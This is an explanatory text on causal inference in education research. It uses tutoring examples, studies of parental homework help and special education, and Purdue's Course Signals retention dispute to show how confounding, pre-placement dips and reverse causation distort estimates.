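Another check uses an outcome that the intervention could not have affected. Newman and Kohn describe a study of sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower colon for cancer. Screened people had 0.41 times the odds of death from cancers within reach of the instrument, but 0.96 times the odds of death from cancers beyond it. If healthier habits explained the first result, they should also have reduced deaths from cancers beyond the instrument's reach. The E-value for 0.41 (using its inverse, 2.4) is about 4.3, so only a strong hidden factor could explain the result, and it would also have to affect only one end of the colon. Newman and Kohn add that the comparison has become less secure, because cancers in the two parts may differ biologically.

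A school could run this check with absences from the term before tutoring. If tutored students had already missed more days than untutored students with the same propensity score, the score doesn't account for some difference between the groups. The analyst must leave those absences out of the propensity model for this check, because including them would tend to balance them even if the model still lacked other relevant variables.

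An association can pass a check for confounding and still not be causal. Two large studies found less heart disease among people who took vitamin E. If health-conscious habits explained this, people who took other vitamins should also have had less heart disease, but they did not. Newman found this convincing enough to take vitamin E for a while. Randomized trials later found no benefit.

Adding variables until the coefficient stops moving is also unreliable. Greenland and Robins explain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that odds ratios, which logistic regression produces, can change after adjustment even when there is no confounding. Suppose tutoring, assigned by lot, lowers dropout from 80% to 50% in one half of a school and from 50% to 20% in the other. The odds ratio is 0.25 in each half but 0.29 in the school as a whole, even though the unadjusted figure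 is free of confounding.

### Two models and a missing variable

Weighting depends on a good model of who gets tutoring, and the g-formula depends on a good model of students' later outcomes. A doubly robust estimator uses both and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. It predicts every student's outcome with tutoring, then adjusts the average prediction using the weighted prediction errors for students who were tutored.

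Suppose an analyst of the 1,000-student school uses a crude outcome model that ignores risk and predicts a 32.8% dropout rate for anyone with a tutor. Among tutored high-risk students the prediction is 7.2 points too low, and among tutored low-risk students it is 28.8 points too high. With the correct propensity scores, these groups represent 20% and 80% of the school, so the correction is:

0.2 × 7.2 − 0.8 × 28.8 = −21.6 points

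Adding it to 32.8% gives 11.2%, the right answer. If the outcome model is correct but the analyst wrongly gives everyone a propensity score of 0.2, the answer is again 11.2%, because the outcome model makes no errors on average in either group and so the bad weights don't change the estimate. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 32.8%, the same as the naive figure.

When both models are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of their errors. If the weights are 10% too large and the predictions are five points off, the bias is about half a point. Statisticians therefore like to combine doubly robust estimators with machine learning, which can find curves and interactions that a simple regression would miss but seldom gets them exactly right. They usually fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that overfitting to particular students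 does not carry over into the estimate. *Causal methods for observational research* (Almasi-Hashiani, Nedjat and Mansournia, 2018) recommends one such method, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, for its double protection against bias.

That protection covers mistakes in the form of the models but not missing variables. In the school where the counsellor knew who planned to leave, the recorded data give high-risk students a propensity score of 0.8 and dropout rates of 43.75% with tutoring and 35% without. With enough data, sufficiently flexible propensity and outcome models will learn all three numbers and describe the records correctly, but the doubly robust estimate will still be that tutoring raises dropout by about one percentage point. Records from a thousand identical schools would only narrow the interval around that wrong estimate. Recording which students had told the counsellor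 they planned to leave would correct it, even with the simplest of the methods above.

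## Homework help and special education: estimates that changed sign, 1988–2026

Parents help with homework, and schools place students in special education, partly for reasons that no data set records. In large American surveys, simple comparisons made both kinds of help look harmful. Later studies adjusted for more of each child's history or compared the child's results before and after the help began, and many of the estimates shrank or changed sign. Before-and-after comparisons remove much of the confounding, but they can make useless help look effective.

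### Poor marks as a reason for helping

Hill and Tyson's 2009 meta-analysis pooled 50 studies of parental involvement and achievement in middle school. It covered involvement at school, such as volunteering, and at home, such as helping with homework (Texas Center for Learning Disabilities, *Effects of Parental Involvement in Middle School*, 2013). Moroni, Dumont and colleagues summarise the results in *The Need to Distinguish Between Quantity and Quality in Research* (2015). Achievement had a correlation of 0.39 with "academic socialization", which includes parents' aspirations and their conversations with their children, and 0.19 with involvement at school. Involvement at home had no overall association with achievement, because a negative association for homework help cancelled out the positive ones for other activities. A larger synthesis of 448 studies, cited in *Homework Responsibility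 and Parent–Adolescent Communication* (2026), also found a negative association for homework help and small positive associations for most other kinds of involvement.

Robinson and Harris found a similar pattern in national data in 2014. Li and Hamlin report in *Is Daily Parental Help with Homework Helpful?* (2019) that Robinson and Harris warned the public that parents could do harm by helping with homework, and that major news outlets told parents to stop.

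In 1988 the sociologist Joyce Epstein had suggested another explanation, that parents give more help to children who are already struggling. Ralph McNeal devoted a 2012 paper to this idea, which he called the reactive hypothesis. If it is right, poor marks confound the comparison. A survey that measures help and marks at the same time cannot separate the effect of help on marks from the effect of marks on help. *How Do Student Prior Achievement and Homework Behaviors Relate* points out that most researchers have looked only for the effect of help on marks.

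### Adjusting for background and earlier achievement

Li and Hamlin studied 11,741 children from a national survey that followed American children from kindergarten in 1998. In the spring of first grade, 95% of parents said they gave some help with homework, so Li and Hamlin compared the 29% who helped daily, defined as at least five times a week, with everyone else. The outcomes were reading and mathematics scores in third grade. The table shows how the coefficient on daily help, in standard deviations, changed as they added variables to the regression.

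| What the regression adjusts for | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.149 | −0.180 |
| Family background | −0.066 | −0.103 |
| Also parents' other involvement and expectations, the child's behaviour, and the type of school and area | −0.048 | −0.070 |
| Also first-grade test scores | −0.009 | −0.030 |

A coefficient of −0.15 would put an average child at about the 44th percentile instead of the 50th. Chance could easily explain both coefficients in the last row. Their 95% intervals run from about −0.05 to 0.03 in reading and from −0.06 to just above zero in mathematics, so they are consistent with a small harm or a very small benefit.

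The reactive hypothesis predicts this, but earlier scores account for only about 0.04 of the change in each subject, while family background accounts for about 0.08. Some of the 0.08 may reflect earlier achievement, since the two are related and Li and Hamlin added background first. Still, their model of who helps suggests that parents of first-graders react only weakly to poor results. A child who scored one standard deviation lower in reading was 1.9 percentage points more likely to get daily help, other factors being equal. Poorer families and Black, Hispanic and Asian families were also more likely to help every day. Much of the apparent harm therefore seems to come from social disadvantage.

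Some of the confounding would instead tend to make the help look better than it is, because parents who helped daily also had higher expectations for their children and did more educational activities with them at home.

First-grade scores are an imperfect adjustment. They come from the same school year as the reports of help, so they may already include part of its benefit. They also measure ability with error, like the pretests in the Head Start dispute.

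### The families likeliest to help

Li and Hamlin then asked whether the association depended on how likely a family was to help every day, given everything recorded about it. The predicted chance was 41% for a poor Black family whose child had low scores, and 20% for a well-off white family whose child had high scores. (Low and high here mean one standard deviation from the average.)

Daily homework help was associated with higher scores in families likely to give it and lower scores in families unlikely to. Where a family's propensity to help was one standard deviation above average, children with daily help scored an estimated 0.02 higher in reading and 0.05 higher in mathematics than children without it. Where the propensity was one standard deviation below average, they scored an estimated 0.09 lower in reading and about 0.10 lower in mathematics. An average over all families hides both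 patterns because they nearly cancel out.

Li and Hamlin suggest that struggling children benefit from the attention, while children from affluent families may become less independent if their parents help too much. This is plausible, but hidden confounding could produce the same pattern. If a well-off parent starts helping a high-scoring child every night, and nothing in the survey data predicts it, the parent may know about a problem that the tests missed. A poor parent who works long hours and still helps every night may be unusually devoted in other ways. The help would look harmful in the first family and useful in the second, even if it had no effect in either.

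Li and Hamlin acknowledge part of this problem. Love, emotional support and commitment, which the data don't record, could inflate the estimated benefit among families likely to help. They also warn that parents may overstate how often they help, and that the frequency of help doesn't measure its quality. Their results are a good reason to reject the advice that parents should stop helping, but only weak evidence that daily help raises scores.

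### Help that children find intrusive

Moroni and colleagues directly studied the quality of parents' homework help among 1,685 sixth-graders in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Students reported how often their parents helped and what the help was like. Supportive parents, for example, tried to find out exactly what the child had not understood, while intrusive parents always interfered. The outcomes were a reading test and the student's grade in German.

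In Moroni and colleagues' study, the unadjusted coefficient for how often parents helped with homework was −0.24 for the reading test. Adjusting for an earlier test and family background shrank it to −0.10, which was still statistically significant. When they replaced frequency with quality, the adjusted coefficients were +0.13 for supportive help and −0.21 for intrusive help. The results for German grades were almost the same. Frequent help was correlated much more strongly with intrusive help (0.41) than with supportive help (0.13), so a study that only counts how often parents help is partly measuring intrusive help.

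*Parental involvement and student creativity* also cites a meta-analysis in which supportive homework help was positively associated with mathematics achievement and intrusive help was negatively associated with it. *Parental homework involvement and students' mathematics achievement* suggests that younger children may tolerate parental control better than adolescents do, which could help explain why Li and Hamlin's first-graders show less sign of harm than the Swiss sixth-graders.

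Intrusive help could well do harm, since a child whose parent takes over gets less practice and may lose confidence. But the reactive hypothesis applies here too, and Moroni and colleagues cite research showing that parents become more controlling when their children do badly. In their study, students described the help in February and March of sixth grade, after the semester that the German grades covered. They had taken the earlier test in November of fifth grade. If a child's work deteriorated during the roughly 15 months in between, the parents may have started to interfere in response, and adjusting for the earlier test would not account for this.

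Studies in which researchers trained parents to help with homework provide better evidence, because poor marks did not determine which children got the help. *Parent Involvement in Homework* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 14 such studies. Children of trained parents completed more homework and had fewer problems with it, and those in elementary school may have done better academically. Across the review's 20 correlational studies, parents' help was associated with lower achievement in middle school and higher achievement in elementary and high school. The training studies measure the effect of help from trained parents, which may be larger than the effect of the help parents usually give.

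### From matched students to the same student

Special education provides individual teaching and other support to more than one in seven American students. To qualify, a student must have a disability that harms their educational performance, so poor results are effectively an entry requirement. In Massachusetts, students who were in special education throughout a recent study averaged 0.88 standard deviations below the state mean in reading, while students who were never in it averaged 0.17 above. A naive comparison of the two groups makes special education appear to lower reading scores by more than one standard deviation.

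Morgan and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2010 by matching students on propensity scores, using the same national survey as Li and Hamlin. Hwang (2024) reports in *Label to Help* that special education was still associated with lower reading scores, but had no significant association with mathematics scores or behaviour problems. Hwang advises caution because the matching may have omitted some confounders. Teachers, parents and psychologists examine students closely before a school places them in special education, and a survey will miss much of what they see.

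Children who receive the most intensive support may have no comparable peers without support. *The impact of early special educational needs provision on later hospital admissions*, an English study of children born with a cleft lip or palate, found good overlap between children with the lighter form of support and children with none. Overlap was very poor for children with the most intensive support, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

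Other researchers compared students with themselves. Suppose a student averages −0.9 before placement and −0.8 afterwards, while other students average 0.2. A naive comparison of −0.8 with 0.2 suggests great harm, but the student has improved by 0.1. Economists make this comparison for many students at once by giving each one a separate constant in the regression, called a student fixed effect:

score = student's own level + effect × (1 after placement, 0 before) + everything else that changes

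The student's own level accounts for every trait that stays constant, including unrecorded ones such as a lifelong difficulty with reading. Only students who enter or leave special education during the study contribute to the estimated effect, because the others have no "before" and "after" to compare.

Hanushek, Kain and Rivkin applied this idea to students' yearly progress in 2002. *Special Education Substantially Improves Learning* (Coffey, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gain in that study at roughly 0.04 standard deviations a year. In *The Effects of Special Education on the Academic Performance of Students*, Schwartz, Hopkins and Stiefel (2021) followed students with learning disabilities in New York City, whose scores rose by 0.12 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.10 in reading and writing. The Hechinger Report's *New answers to old questions about special education*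 equates these gains to 18% and 16% of the usual gap between students with and without disabilities. Schwartz and colleagues found the largest gains among students who entered special education in earlier grades.

They also kept counting students who had left special education as treated. Students often leave because they have improved, so counting their later good results as untreated would make special education look less effective.

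### Ashenfelter's dip

A fixed effect removes lasting differences between students, but not temporary ones. The same problem arises in studies of job training. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter showed that the earnings of people who entered American government training programmes had fallen shortly before they joined, a pattern now called "Ashenfelter's dip". People often sign up because they have just lost a job or had a bad year, and many of them would have found work again anyway. If someone who normally earns $20,000 earns $12,000 in the year before training and $20,000 again afterwards, a before-and-after comparison would make the training appear to raise earnings by $8,000, even if it had no effect.

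A school can make the same mistake if it helps students after one unusually bad year. In the table, three groups of students all score −0.5 in the year before help begins. The help has no effect, and other students average zero in both years.

| Why the students scored −0.5 | Score after help | Compared with other students | Compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting difficulty | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
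| One bad year | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A decline of 0.1 a year | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

When students' difficulties are lasting, comparing those who get help with other students makes the help look harmful, but comparing them with themselves over time gives the right answer. When the difficulties are temporary, the comparison over time makes the help look better than it is. Barnow's simulated Head Start children showed the same false gain when a single unreliable test decided who got a place. When students are getting steadily worse, both comparisons make useless help look harmful.

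An analyst needs several scores from before the help began, not just one, to tell whether a student's results were level, falling steadily or unusually low in the final year.

### The V in three states

Coffey and colleagues used several years of earlier scores to study students in Massachusetts, Indiana and Connecticut who first entered special education in grades 4 to 8. Their event study replaces the single "after placement" variable with a separate coefficient for each year before and after placement. Each coefficient shows how far students' scores in that year differ from their own scores in the last year before placement. These are the results for Massachusetts, in standard deviations, where year 0 is the first year in special education.

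| Year | Reading and writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| −3 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| −2 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.084 |
| +1 | 0.101 | 0.142 |
| +2 | 0.171 | 0.195 |
| +3 | 0.218 | 0.249 |

These numbers form a V on a graph, and the graphs for the other two states are similar. Scores fall by about 0.02 to 0.04 each year before placement and then rise. Coffey and colleagues attribute the fall to needs that ordinary teaching does not meet, which leave a student further behind each year until support begins.

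If scores would have kept falling without placement, comparing later scores with the last score before placement understates the benefit. Coffey and colleagues therefore extend the earlier decline as a straight line and measure how far later scores are from it. Within three years, students score 0.2 to 0.4 above the line.

This also helps explain why earlier studies found smaller gains. A simple fixed-effects analysis roughly compares the average of the four Massachusetts coefficients before placement with the average of the four after it. The difference is 0.07 in reading and writing and 0.10 in mathematics, close to the New York figures. This gain is smaller because the baseline includes the higher scores from years −4 to −2, and the average after placement mixes the small gains of the first year with the larger ones that follow.

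The gains were similar for students with learning disabilities, emotional disabilities, health conditions and speech or language difficulties. They also appeared across income groups, among Black, Hispanic and white students, and in urban, suburban and rural schools.

Easier testing conditions could have produced a false gain, because students in special education may have a test read aloud to them or use a calculator. Massachusetts records these accommodations, and adjusting for them reduced the gain in year +3 only from 0.218 to 0.208 in reading and writing, and from 0.249 to no lower than 0.238 in mathematics.

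### How much a bad year could explain

Coffey and colleagues consider whether scores might have started rising without special education. They write that there is "no empirical or theoretical justification" for expecting schools to place students just when their results were about to recover. But Ashenfelter's dip is a reason to expect this. If schools place students after their worst year, the placements will come just before a recovery even if the schools don't foresee it.

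The Massachusetts figures may show such a dip. Reading and writing scores fell by 0.017, then 0.032, then 0.055 as placement approached, and mathematics scores fell by 0.019, 0.043 and 0.050. Either a growing learning problem or a temporary bad year just before placement could explain the accelerating decline.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without special education. The next table shows the effect in year +3, calculated from the Massachusetts coefficients under four assumptions about what would have happened.

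| Without special education, scores would have ... | Reading and writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| kept falling at the average rate of years −4 to −1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| recovered from any extra fall in year −1, then kept falling at the earlier rate | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| stayed at the level of year −1 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| recovered completely to the level of year −4 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Even if the students would have recovered fully without special education, some benefit remains, because they end up above where they were four years before placement. A temporary setback can explain a return to a student's normal level but not a rise above it, unless the setback had already begun by then. The timing also fits poorly with a single bad year, after which most of the rebound should come at once. In reading and writing, the gain in the first year of special education (0.031) was smaller than in any of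 the next three.

One weakness is that the two ends of the V come from different students. The states test only grades 3 to 8. Unless students repeat a grade, only those who enter special education in grade 7 or 8 have a score from four years before the first placement year, and only those who enter in grade 4 or 5 have one from three years after it. A student placed in grade 4 has just one earlier score, so the projected decline for that student comes entirely from students placed later. Coffey and colleagues found gains for each grade of entry from 5 to 8, so the mix of students is less likely to have created the V, but the long-run figures still combine two groups of students.

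The similar gains across disabilities are also ambiguous. Coffey and colleagues argue that all these students had a disability that was holding back their schoolwork, and that different kinds of support can all improve access to teaching. But students recovering from a bad year would also show similar gains, whatever their diagnosis.

### Putting bounds on the trend

Coffey and colleagues used a method by Rambachan and Roth, as well as a straight line, to model the trend that would have occurred without placement. The method allows this trend to bend by a limited amount each year. The analyst chooses the limit, M, and reports every effect possible under that limit.

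In Massachusetts, reading and writing scores fell by 0.055 in the last year before placement. If the yearly change can shift by at most 0.02 from one year to the next (M = 0.02), the most favourable changes without special education would be −0.035, −0.015 and +0.005 over the next three years. These would put the student 0.045 below the starting point by year +2. The actual score was 0.171 above it, so the effect is at least 0.216, before allowing for chance. After allowing for chance, Coffey and colleagues can rule out effects below 0.18 in reading and writing and below 0.20 in mathematics, in both Massachusetts and Indiana. If M is 0.04, the lowest possible effect in the Massachusetts reading and writing example falls to about 0.10, but Coffey and colleagues still found significant gains in the third year.

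The bounds guard against less in the first year than they appear to. If the true decline was 0.0245 a year and bad luck put students 0.0305 below that trend in year −1, their scores would fall by 0.055 into that year and rise by 0.006 the year after. The yearly change would then shift by 0.061, which is more than the bounds allow even at M = 0.04. By the third year, the permitted changes in slope have added up enough for the bounds to cover this kind of rebound easily. The evidence for a gain after three years is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an immediate gain.

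### Students not yet placed

Coffey and colleagues also compared students who had just entered special education with students who would enter in a later grade. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change in scores from the first group's. If both groups' scores would have fallen at the same rate without special education, the subtraction removes that decline. The estimates were close to those from the straight-line projection.

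This comparison removes a shared decline, but it can exaggerate the effect of a dip. If special education did nothing and every student scored 0.1 below normal only in the year before placement, students placed in grade 5 would improve by 0.1 between grades 4 and 5. Students placed in grade 6 would fall by 0.1 over the same period. Subtracting the second change from the first would give an apparent benefit of 0.2, twice the size of the dip.

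A dip that large would also show up before placement, with students about to enter special education falling by 0.1 between grades 3 and 4 while the others stayed level. Coffey and colleagues saw no such decline, which is better evidence against a large dip than the agreement between their two estimates.

Another problem is that the comparison group includes only students who later entered special education. Struggling students who recovered on their own are less likely to be in that group, so the comparison may understate how often scores recover without special education and overstate its benefit. Students whom a school assessed but did not place would be a useful additional comparison, though they may have had milder difficulties.

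Together, these checks make it hard to attribute the whole gain to recovery from a temporary bad year. The size of the gain is still uncertain, and for students like those in Massachusetts, a gain of about 0.1 to 0.4 after three years seems defensible. The result does not extend to students with the most severe disabilities, whom schools usually identify before they take any state tests.

### A limit on places in Texas

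Texas required school districts to reduce the share of students in special education to 8.5%. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, Ballis and Heath (2019) found that this requirement led to sharp cuts in special education and significantly reduced how far students went in school. Because the cuts came from a state policy, this evidence does not depend on when a student had a bad year.

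According to Hwang, they estimated that losing access lowered high school completion by 51.9 percentage points and college enrolment by 37.9 points. The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. They apply only to students on the margin of eligibility, and taking support away from a student who relies on it may do more damage than never providing it. Still, the effects are in the same direction as those on test scores, and a rebound after a bad year cannot explain them.

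### Suspensions and absences

Special education may help students learn and still harm them in other ways. Hwang followed students with learning disabilities in Indiana and compared their results before and after placement. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.08 in reading and writing. But their chance of suspension or expulsion also rose by 1.8 percentage points, and they had about 0.1 more days of unexcused absence.

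Hwang suggests that the label itself may be responsible. Students may think less of themselves after a diagnosis, and teachers and parents may expect less of them. If so, the harm is real, and better adjustment for confounding will not remove it.

The same result could occur if a student's behaviour was already getting worse before the school arranged special education and kept getting worse at the same rate. In a comparison of averages before and after placement, the later decline would look like an effect of placement. Hwang acknowledges that changes in a student's circumstances could bias the estimates.

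Coffey and colleagues' attendance figures show how much an estimated effect can depend on the trend before placement. In Massachusetts, attendance fell substantially before placement and then levelled off. This suggests a benefit if the earlier decline would otherwise have continued at the same rate, but allowing even a slight change in that trend makes the result compatible with no effect. In Indiana, they found no decline in overall attendance before placement and no substantial change afterwards, which gives little support to the idea that special education keeps students away from school. Suspensions need the same year-by-year analysis to show whether they were already rising before the students received a label.

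## Early warning systems and the Course Signals dispute, 2007–2014

An early warning system is a procedure or piece of software that flags students at risk of failing or dropping out, so that staff can act in time. It assesses students less closely than teachers and psychologists do before placing a student in special education. One of the best-known systems, Purdue University's Course Signals, seemed to raise the graduation rate by about a fifth. Much of that gain may have come from the way Purdue grouped its students, an error that made the intervention look better rather than worse than it was.

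### From records to a flag

The simplest systems apply a rule, such as flagging every student whose grade average falls below a set level (*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, 2023). Other systems fit a model to the records of earlier students, whose outcomes are known, and use it to give each current student a risk score. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) lists the usual methods as logistic regression, gradient boosting and random forests, the last two of which combine many decision trees. Support staff see the scores on a dashboard or receive alerts. A model can find patterns that staff have missed, but it needs data on many past students, so small school districts may have to use records from other districts.

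Early warning systems are common in the United States. Yang (2024), in *DMP_AI*, cites a 2016 report finding that slightly more than half of public high schools had one, and a 2014 study finding that about 90% of four-year colleges did.

Staff try to prevent the failures that an early warning system predicts. Suppose a school flags 100 students, 60 of whom would fail without help, and tutoring saves 15 of them, so 45 fail. Someone checking the forecasts would count those 15 as false alarms, along with the 40 who would have passed anyway, so the better the tutoring works, the less accurate the system looks. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) object that institutions mostly benchmark predictive systems on accuracy, with no accountability for improving outcomes.

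### Traffic lights at Purdue

Purdue did look at outcomes. *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, a post on the education technology blog e-Literate, lists four main predictors in Purdue's system, which John Campbell's team developed: how often students logged in to the course website, whether they handed in their assignments, what grades they got, and whether they joined online discussions. The software compared each of these with the class average. It also used earlier grades, admission test scores and background, so a week without logging in counted for more for a student on academic probation than for an honours student living on campus.

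Each student got a red, yellow or green light, and those in trouble got emails urging them to visit the tutoring centre. Campbell's team believed that struggling first-year students often don't know when they need help or how to get it. A student who learned to ask for help might keep the habit, so it was reasonable to hope for benefits beyond the course.

In autumn 2009 Purdue University extended Signals to more than 11,000 students in over 500 sections of introductory "gateway" courses, according to its announcement *Signals tells students how they're doing even before the test* (2009). By the end of October it had partnered with the software company SunGard Higher Education to bring Signals to other institutions.

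In a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, Matthew Pistilli and two colleagues published retention figures for students who entered Purdue in 2007. The average scores on the SAT, an admission test, come from Campbell and Arnold's slides, *Course Signals*.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Average SAT score | Retained after one year | Retained after four years |
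|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 1155 | 83.44% | 69.40% |
| One | 1,311 | 1133 | 96.57% | 86.50% |
| Two or more | 207 | 1102 | 97.58% | 93.24% |

Students who took the most Signals courses had the lowest average test scores, so better preparation, at least as measured by those scores, does not explain the gap. Pistilli and colleagues pointed out that many students arrive with credit for gateway courses or test out of them. The weaker students who remain are the ones who encounter Signals. Ordinary confounding by indication should therefore have made the software look worse than it was.

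In September 2013, Purdue's newsletter credited Signals with raising six-year graduation rates by 21.48% among students who had taken at least two Signals courses (Purdue Today, 2013). Pistilli called two "the magic number".

### Taking more courses because they stayed

In *Course Signals and Analytics*, Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology, had already noted that among students who entered in 2009, those who took exactly one Signals course were about one percentage point less likely to return for a second year than those who took none. In the 2007 cohort, those who took one course had been 13 points more likely to return. If Signals worked, it is hard to see why one course would stop helping within two years, even if taking more courses helped more.

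Caulfield suggested that students who drop out midyear take fewer Signals courses because they take fewer courses of any kind. *A simple less mathematical way to understand the course signals issue* (2013), a post on his blog Hapgood, compares this with car accidents. People who have had more accidents live longer on average, because each extra year of life is another chance to have one.

A simple example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 students start college and the software has no effect on anyone. After the autumn term, 200 leave. The other 800 finish the year, and 720 of them (90%) return for a second year. A student can take at most one Signals course each term, and whether they take one is unrelated to whether they will leave. The table gives the share of students who return, for three ways of spreading the software across courses.

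| Who takes a Signals course | No Signals course | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the students in each term, at random | 60% (180 of 300) | 72% (360 of 500) | 90% (180 of 200) |
| 90% in autumn and half in spring, at random | 60% (36 of 60) | 62% (360 of 580) | 90% (324 of 360) |
| Half in autumn; in spring, 80% of those who took one in autumn and 20% of the others | 69% (288 of 420) | 55% (144 of 260) | 90% (288 of 320) |

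Students who took two Signals courses have a return rate of 90% in every row, because nobody who left after autumn could have taken a second one. The rate for students who took one course depends on when they took it. In the second row, most students take their first Signals course in their first term, so the early leavers have taken one too, and one course looks hardly better than none. In the third row, Signals courses come in sequences, such as two terms of calculus, so many of the students with only one course left before the second, which makes taking one course look harmful.

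The second and third rows resemble the 2009 cohort, and by then Purdue had put the software into hundreds of introductory sections. But weaker students in those courses could also explain why taking one course was associated with slightly lower retention, and the published figures cannot separate the two explanations.

Caulfield's own arithmetic, on Hapgood, was less rigorous. He imagined that a quarter of all courses used Signals, and compared a student who took four courses and left with one who took ten over the year. He estimated the chance of taking at least two Signals courses at about 16% for the first student and 75% for the second, and warned readers to check his maths. The first figure should be 26%, which is still far below the second. He also thought that wider adoption alone would eliminate the advantage of one Signals course over none. But if every course were equally likely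 to use the software, the odds of returning would be 2.5 times as high with one Signals course as with none, at any level of adoption. The advantage shrinks when the software is concentrated in the first term.

This bias may have been larger in Purdue's figures than in the example. Pistilli and colleagues described the Signals group as students who had experienced the system "at least once in their academic career at Purdue". If they grouped students that way, someone who first took a Signals course in the third year counted as a Signals student retained after the first year, even though the course came too late to affect that.

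This is reverse causation in the strict sense, because staying enrolled (the outcome) increased the number of Signals courses a student took (the supposed cause). It is also the immortal time bias seen in the school with tutoring places in March. Tutoring looks harmful when early disengagement prompts it, but at Purdue the software looked helpful because students who stayed enrolled had more contact with it.

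The remedy is again to fix a date, group students by the courses they have taken by then, and count only later departures. In the example, an analyst who starts with the 800 students who finished the year finds that 90% return, whether they took no Signals courses, one or two. Caulfield proposed much the same check. It would prevent later enrolment from affecting how students are grouped, but would not adjust for differences in ability or motivation.

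### Chocolates

In October 2013 Alfred Essa, head of research and analytics at McGraw-Hill Education, turned Caulfield's idea into a simulation. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that his simulated students received chocolates instead of taking Signals classes, and that the chocolates had no effect on whether a student stayed. Students who received two or more chocolates still had better retention, because those who stayed longer had more chances to receive them.

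Essa had earlier helped to design a competing product, but anyone can check his argument by repeating the exercise. It showed that Purdue's pattern could arise without any benefit from Signals, but it did not rule out a benefit, because the same figures can reflect both a real effect and a bias from continued enrolment.

Pistilli defended the retention claim to the reporter Carl Straumsheim but said it needed more research. *Student retention software comes under microscope* (Straumsheim, 2013) quoted him calling the work "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates". Caulfield understandably took this to mean that Purdue had not corrected for continued enrolment. Pistilli was willing to discuss sharing data but said that open access could violate students' privacy. Michael Feldstein replied in e-Literate's *Purdue's Non-Answer on Course Signals* that privacy was no obstacle, because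 testing the claim required only anonymous totals.

Purdue did not publish a count of students by the term in which they took each Signals course and the term in which they left, which would have settled most of the argument about timing. About two years later, a university spokesman was still citing "raw data" in which students with at least two Signals courses had graduation rates 20% higher, according to e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition*. By then, none of the project's researchers worked at Purdue.

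The claim had mattered well beyond Purdue because Blackboard and Desire2Learn, two large suppliers of course software, had modelled their own warning systems on Signals. There was also little other evidence. *The efficacy of learning analytics interventions in higher education*, a systematic review, found 689 papers, of which only 11 evaluated whether an intervention worked.

### What the dispute left open

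Nobody in the dispute challenged Purdue's earlier finding that students got better grades in courses that used Signals. In one statistics course, 56.9% of students got an A or B with the software, compared with 30.45% in an earlier semester without it, and the share with a D or F fell from 31.07% to 13.8%. Both semesters had the same professor and were at the same time of year. The problem of continued enrolment does not affect these results, because each student counts once in a single course.

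The grade comparisons are still before-and-after, and other things at Purdue were changing. Caulfield noted that two-year retention among students with no Signals course rose from 73% in the 2007 cohort to 82% in the 2009 cohort. If the whole university was improving, a course might have improved without the software. An instructor who adopts a new warning system may also change the teaching or grading. The grades are a reason to think Signals helped within courses, but they don't establish how much.

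Better grades may not improve retention either. In EDUCAUSE's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About*, Caulfield suggested that students might work harder in a course with warnings and neglect their other courses. He added that low grades can reflect money or family trouble, which a better grade would not fix. He expected a corrected analysis to find a positive effect on retention, but one well below 21%. That guess seems fair, but it can't be checked without the data. The size of the effect matters as much as its sign to a university choosing how to spend its money, because a smaller effect might be no better than what it could get from coaching or financial aid.

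### Students who choose to come

Signals urged students to go to the tutoring centre, but the students decided whether to go. This choice creates another bias, which can remain even when an analyst compares students with the same risk score.

In a hypothetical group of 200 students, everyone has a risk score of 30%, and the score is right on average. Half are determined to finish and have a 20% chance of dropping out. The other half are less committed and have a 40% chance. The college has no record of commitment. It offers drop-in tutoring that has no effect, and 60 of the determined students come, along with 20 of the others.

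| | Students | Drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Came to tutoring | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Did not come | 120 | 40 (33.3%) |

Among students with the same predicted risk, tutoring appears to lower the dropout rate by 8.3 points even though it has no effect. The counsellor who knew which students planned to leave made tutoring look worse, because she found tutors for students who were at higher risk than their records suggested.

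Real tutoring centres often report differences in the same direction. Peterson (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Visits to the Learning Resource Center*, examined five years of records from California State University Channel Islands, which has one drop-in centre mainly for mathematics and another for writing. Of first-year students who visited neither, 75.3% were still enrolled a year later, compared with 84.1% of those who used only the mathematics centre, 83.1% of those who used only the writing centre and 91.7% of those who used both. Peterson wrote that visitors' higher pass rates could be due to the visits, the students' own initiative, or both. Visitors also attempted more units of coursework than non-visitors, which suggests that they were more committed from the start, or at least had more time to study.

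Self-selection can make help look bad, although the more common worry is that motivated students seek help and make it look good. Among returning students at the same university, 57.4% of those who used only the mathematics centre graduated within two years, compared with 62.8% of those who used neither centre and 71.4% of those who used only the writing centre. Students may go to a mathematics centre because they are stuck, or because they are taking longer degrees.

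Companies that sell student-support software have an interest in comparisons that make the support look effective. One of them, EAB, compared students' actual persistence with its own model's forecasts at more than two dozen institutions. In *Who could benefit the most from more advising?*, published on the company's website, Venit (2021) reported that first-year students who met an adviser at least once in a term did three to six points better than forecast, and students with the lowest forecasts did five to eight points better. Venit conceded that such an analysis cannot establish causation, but then said that schools could "feel confident that new advising investments will pay off".

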